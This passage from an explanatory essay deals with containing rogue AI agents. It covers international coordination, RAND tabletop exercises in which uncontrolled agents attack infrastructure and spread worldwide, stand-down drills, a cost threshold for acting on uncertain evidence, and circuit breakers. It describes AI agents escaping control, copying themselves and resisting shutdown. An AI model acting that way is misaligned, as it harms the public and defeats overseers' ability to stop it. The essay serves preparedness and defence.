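Governments might coordinate without first negotiating a treaty. Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, suggests that international organisations adapt their existing arrangements. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together many countries' financial authorities, could extend its crisis procedures to shocks caused by AI. If it also covered payments by rogue agents, it could help cut off their money in several countries at once. In August 2026, more than 120 technology organisations proposed a shared system for tracking rogue agents, according to *Agents Attack*.

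The closest thing to a rehearsal is a set of four two-hour exercises that RAND began in spring 2025, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). About 50 people played the president's senior security advisers. Of these, 17 were current or former government officials and most of the rest were researchers. The first half opened after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

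Many players thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. They wanted to shut down infected machines but thought the government had little ability to do so. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first or what the side effects would be, and they said the country had no plan and no means to carry one out. The exercises can't show how hard it would be to remove real copies, because RAND's researchers decided how far the fictional ones had spread. They are better evidence about preparation, because the officials among the players knew what their own agencies could do.

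Organisations can rehearse on a smaller scale with agents they still control. Homeland Security Newswire describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have done so and have lost access to its systems. The organisation should run the drill while the agents are working as a team, because they may do things together that wouldn't show up in a test of one alone. The drill wouldn't help remove copies on other people's computers, but it would make the easiest form of containment, stopping agents before they escape, more dependable.

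### Acting on uncertain evidence

The players in RAND's exercises had to choose a response before they knew who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict that might extend to Taiwan, but if it was a rogue agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of important infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

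Officials facing real copies might be unsure even whether there was an outbreak. Let *p* be the probability that there is one. Acting today costs *C*₀, whether or not the outbreak is real. If officials wait a week, they will know for certain, but removing the copies will then cost *C*₁. Assuming that either response would work, waiting is cheaper on average only if

*p* < *C*₀/*C*₁

Suppose suspending doubtful accounts today would cost $100 million in lost business, while stopping an outbreak next week would require a network shutdown costing $2 billion. Officials should act today if they think the chance of a real outbreak is above 5%. They should act on even weaker evidence if the shutdown might fail.

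This doesn't mean they should react to every suspicion. In the earlier false-alarm example, investigators who suspected an agent after a serious outage were right only about 2% of the time. That probability is too low to justify the $100 million measure, but it would justify a $10 million one, for which the threshold is 0.5%.

Officials would be right, however, to wait until they were nearly certain before using the most drastic measures. Blacking out a country does about as much damage today as it will next week, so *C*₀/*C*₁ is close to one. Gruetzemacher says that Class 2 measures require extremely high confidence, and concedes that officials may not be able to get it quickly. If a government has prepared only a blackout, sensible officials will wait while the copies spread. Preparing less damaging measures as well would let them start with those on weak evidence and keep the harsher ones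 in reserve.

Fear of blame would encourage further delay. Disconnecting a cloud company by mistake harms identifiable customers that same day, while waiting until tomorrow appears to harm nobody. Officials may also remember that the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job over the 1976 vaccination campaign.

Circuit breakers would automate some of these decisions instead of leaving them to officials. A cloud company could agree in advance to cut a customer's outgoing traffic for an hour if the same unexplained model appeared on many of its machines. Gruetzemacher argues that companies could install such breakers now with little political difficulty, and that a breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker fails. The settings would still be hard to choose. If a breaker tripped too easily, an attacker could shut down a company by imitating an outbreak, and the company's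 staff would be tempted to turn the breaker off after a few false alarms.
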